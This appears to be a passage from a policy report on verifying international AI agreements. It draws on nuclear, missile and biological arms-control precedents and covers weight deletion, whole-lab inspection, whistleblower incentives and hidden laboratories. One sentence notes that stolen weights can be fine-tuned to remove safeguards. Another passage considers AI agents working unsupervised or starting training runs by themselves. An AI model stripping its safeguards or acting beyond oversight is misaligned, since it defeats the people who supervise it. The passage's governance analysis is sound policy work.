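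Chip controls can therefore limit some harms much more than others. A government that wanted to read every citizen's messages, run millions of fake accounts or automate a large research programme would need thousands of chips or more. But a group that wants help with a pathogen, or with one flaw in a power company's software, may need only one copy of a model and a few weeks. It could also fine-tune the model on a small cluster to remove its safeguards, then pass on the modified version.

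A thief may not need to own the chips. The group that accessed Mythos Preview used hardware that Anthropic was paying for, and a company with stolen weights could rent a server under another name. A cloud provider could check its customers' identities, but someone running a private copy on 16 rented chips would look much like any other small customer.

### Deleting a file that may have copies

If developers or governments decided that a model was too dangerous to keep, inspectors could compare the file's hash with the developer's records to make sure it was the right model, then watch someone destroy the drives that held it. But they couldn't establish that no other drive had the same file.

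Nuclear inspectors had an easier version of this problem in South Africa, which disclosed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared that with the amount that was left. Inspectors can't use training records to set a similar limit on the number of copies of a model's weights, because the weights from one training run can be copied any number of times.

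In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed bomb designs and other files seized from the Tinners, a Swiss family that had worked for Khan's network. The next year it disclosed that copies of some of the papers had turned up in the archives of its own federal prosecutors.

Inspectors could obtain stronger evidence about a particular machine by filling its entire storage with random data and then asking for all of it back. If the machine returned everything correctly and quickly, it could not also have kept a large file, provided that the inspectors knew its true capacity and nobody had connected another drive. This test could confirm that a data centre's declared machines no longer held a model, but it wouldn't detect a copy on a drive in someone's desk.

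Encryption could let a developer disable copies of the weights without finding them. The developer would have to store the weights only in encrypted form from the start and keep the key inside a few secure devices. Destroying every copy of the key would then make the encrypted files useless. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copied the decrypted weights would have a usable file. The developer would also have to prove that nobody had copied the key, which is much smaller than the weights and easier to hide.

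Encryption can't help with a model that people have already downloaded. Governments could order websites to remove it, which would make new copies harder to find but leave existing ones on private computers. They could also forbid anyone to run it. MIRI's network monitoring is meant to let inspectors check that a data centre runs only approved models, so a monitored site could not openly serve a forbidden model to millions of people. But someone who had kept a copy could still run it on a few chips elsewhere.

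## What people, records and access can show instead

A data centre's inventory would not show that a model had been copied, but a colleague of the person who copied it may have noticed. The IAEA learns a great deal about nuclear programmes from documents and people, without taking samples. Inspectors of AI could do the same by reading a developer's records, questioning its staff and watching them work. Governments would have to allow this access, though, and would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

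### The IAEA tools that need no radiation

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The agency divides its information into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three, so a state with something to hide has to make its declarations fit evidence that it doesn't control.

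Several of the tools don't depend on radioactivity. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates how feasible an AI version would be.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of computing use | Medium |
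| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database of open sources collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item with the country, the facility and the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and estimates how relevant it is. Analysts discard the irrelevant items and correct the tags, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a similar database to track AI development without anyone's permission.

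The ratings measure how easily somebody could set up each tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database is easy to build because it uses only what people have already published, but a secret project would publish as little as possible. Developers likewise choose what to put in a voluntary report. Inspectors would learn more from a hardware list, but it gets the lowest rating because it needs an international body with the power to demand it.

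### Inspectors inside the laboratory

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for an international slowdown. A week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that the main tool already exists. It proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything.

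Much of this material already exists, because companies log their experiments to keep track of computing costs. According to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. The proposal would let them use either outside agents or the company's own, although a cheating company could tamper with its own agents.

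Access of this kind would help most with questions about purpose, such as whether AI agents in an inference-only data centre are designing a better training method. An inspector who could read the agents' instructions would have a good chance of finding out. Under the proposal, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are research into new capabilities. Inspectors could also limit how long agents work without supervision and make sure that no agent starts a training run by itself.

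Inspectors who started with the largest jobs would catch a big training run but could miss important research that needs little computing, such as the experiments behind RMSNorm. To find work like that, they would have to read the code and messages of people whose computing use looked ordinary.

Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. They would test the model before and after, and block its release if it had improved too much. Because they could see the training data, they could allow training on medicine or safety and forbid other subjects. But training on the allowed subjects might also improve the model on forbidden ones, since general reasoning skills carry over between subjects, as Anthropic found in its experiments on distillation.

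All of this applies to laboratories that inspectors know about. To rule out hidden ones, the proposal relies on counting chips. The main chip suppliers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare the totals with the chips at declared sites, using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Estimates of chip smuggling into China suggest this would be less straightforward than AI Frontiers expects, since even the lowest estimate is far more chips than a secret laboratory would need to break the limits in the MIRI draft treaty.

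### What the missile inspectors did

The proposal's precedent is the Cold War, when Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes one of the most intrusive arrangements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to check that none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

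These inspectors were looking for an object many metres long, so they didn't need to read the engineers' correspondence or understand the factory's research. Whole-lab inspection would require both. The precedent shows that rivals can tolerate resident inspectors, but it doesn't establish whether they would give inspectors that much access.

Inspectors would also be difficult to hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector skilled enough to recognise a disguised training method could expect job offers from the companies under inspection.

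In one study's data on 33 arms-control treaties, states in two-party agreements nearly always inspected each other, as the United States and China would under whole-lab inspection. Agreements with many parties used an international organisation's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party ones. The study also found that states tend not to request special inspections of a suspected cheat with a powerful ally. It suggests letting unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

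### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on or near a violation may reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to obtain this information: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and espionage by national intelligence agencies. They consider these methods unusually quick to set up because none requires new hardware, but say it is unclear how effective any of them would be.

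The case for whistleblowers rests largely on numbers. Suppose each of n people who know about a violation has a chance p of reporting it, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. The table shows the formula's results for those numbers and for an imaginary secret team, using two invented values of p.

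| Project | People | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 94% | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | Over 99% | 41% |
| Gemini | 1,254 | Almost 100% | 71% |
| Imaginary secret team | 20 | 18% | 2% |

The contributor lists probably leave out many people who might also notice something, such as data-centre technicians, builders and suppliers. But a government that planned to cheat would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, which would lower p. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected the programme but learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

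Encrypted messages don't protect an employee who reports to inspectors from an office with hidden cameras or on a compromised computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, where everyone stays for the same length of time, so that nobody outside can tell who reported something. There, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Inspectors could also offer informants asylum or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards might attract false accusations, so inspectors would pay only for accusations they could confirm.

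Interviews might expose a false story that a group has agreed to tell, because its members may contradict each other, but skilled liars could still go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic about both interviews and whistleblowing when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusts.

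Spies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But those agencies may be unwilling to show their evidence, since doing so could expose an informant or a hacked computer. Other governments then have to take the accusation on trust, which many have been slow to do since American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 turned out to be false.

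These methods can also support the technical ones. A state that wants to defeat a monitoring device needs engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including students, so inspectors might be able to contact most of them.

All three methods weaken as AI takes over the work. If AI agents do most of the research, a secret project may need only a few trusted managers and some maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering to refuse illegal work and report it. People could remove that training, but they would know about the violation and could report it.

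### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive checks.

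The Soviet side saw inspections as an opportunity for espionage. Access that reassures one government can expose the other's weaknesses, a problem political scientists call the trade-off between transparency and security. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign governments would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

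Daley argues that in AI this trade-off can be self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying limits the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis may not help, because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable its chips are. An adversary could also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

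Opponents of a treaty can use real technical problems to keep raising the standard for verification. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones that made cheating look easier. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with distributed training, where the evidence for very large runs is still mostly extrapolation.

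AI Frontiers would answer that governments have few secrets left to protect. Employees change jobs, companies circulate research widely among their staff, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. If a rival can already steal most of what an inspector would see, admitting the inspector reveals little more. This is plausible for general methods but much less so for complete code and records, because a thief would get only part of them and might misunderstand that part. A government might also hope to stop leaks by improving security, whereas whole-lab inspection would make the rival's access permanent.

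Daley proposes designing monitoring so that inspectors receive only the evidence of compliance, and the inspected side can check what they collected, kept and passed on. This is nearly the opposite of whole-lab inspection. Daley calls it "filterability" and accepts that nobody knows whether it can work against a determined state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, using cryptography and jointly inspected hardware. They also point out that an inspector walking through a data centre mainly sees the layout, machines and cables, which are what the inspector came to check.

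### Missiles or biotechnology

Whether states will accept inspections may depend on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compared arms control across 24 technologies, asking how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

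| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, initially without on-site inspections | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections | Biotechnology since 1953: a ban with no system of verification |

Missiles have not always been easy to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two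 countries agreed on limits that they could check by satellite.

A biologist can use the same fermenter to make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so a photograph of the equipment reveals little about its use. An inspector who looks closely enough to find out what it is making may also learn a drug company's trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect AI to fall into it because military and civilian AI systems look alike, and both armed forces and companies are adopting AI for all kinds of work.

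Vaynman and Volpe's own data leave some room for doubt. They rate chemical technology the same as biotechnology since 1953. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, are widely used in industry, and play only a small role in the armed forces. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, which the chemical industry helped shape to protect its secrets. Harack and colleagues also object that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider technology that could let inspectors check a computation without seeing the secrets in it.

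Daley places AI computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, and its exact place probably depends on what an agreement limits. Like a missile silo, a large data centre stays in one place and satellites can see it. The jobs running inside are hidden from them, like the contents of a fermenter. The missile treaties would therefore be a reasonable precedent for an agreement that limited only the number and size of large data centres. An agreement on what developers may train, or what research their agents may do, would face the problems of biological arms control.

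Governments could try to make AI easier to inspect physically, as missiles are. For example, limiting the speed of the links between chips would let inspectors rely more on checking cables and less on checking code. But the Soviet armed forces switched to silos for their own reasons, not because of arms control, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their chips flexible.

### Work outside the declared laboratories

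A state can show inspectors everything a particular team does, but as Harack and colleagues point out, it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Inspectors who examine whole labs would have no reason to visit an ordinary office where twenty people worked with 16 H100s. Such a group couldn't compete with the largest developers, but it could fine-tune an open model in hours or test new training methods. Inspectors would have no list of its employees to interview, and few outsiders would know enough to report it.

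The group could also learn from the laboratories under inspection. A researcher who leaves an inspected company remembers which methods worked and which failed, and that knowledge may save a new team months of experiments. Inspectors can check that the researcher took no files, but they can't stop the researcher from using what they remember. AI Frontiers cites such leaks as evidence that inspections would do little harm, but the same leaks would also help anyone working in secret.

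Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states might do better to regulate behaviour than possession. For instance, an agreement might forbid certain cyberattacks, regardless of the model used or its origin. Victims and investigators could then look for the effects of an attack, which are often easier to observe than the training of the model used in it. But they would detect a violation only after it had caused damage.

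Inspectors would also learn how a rival country trains its models. An American might spend two years reading a Chinese developer's code, and a Chinese inspector might do the same in California. If the agreement collapsed, each government could end the other's access to its laboratories but could not take back what the inspectors had learned.
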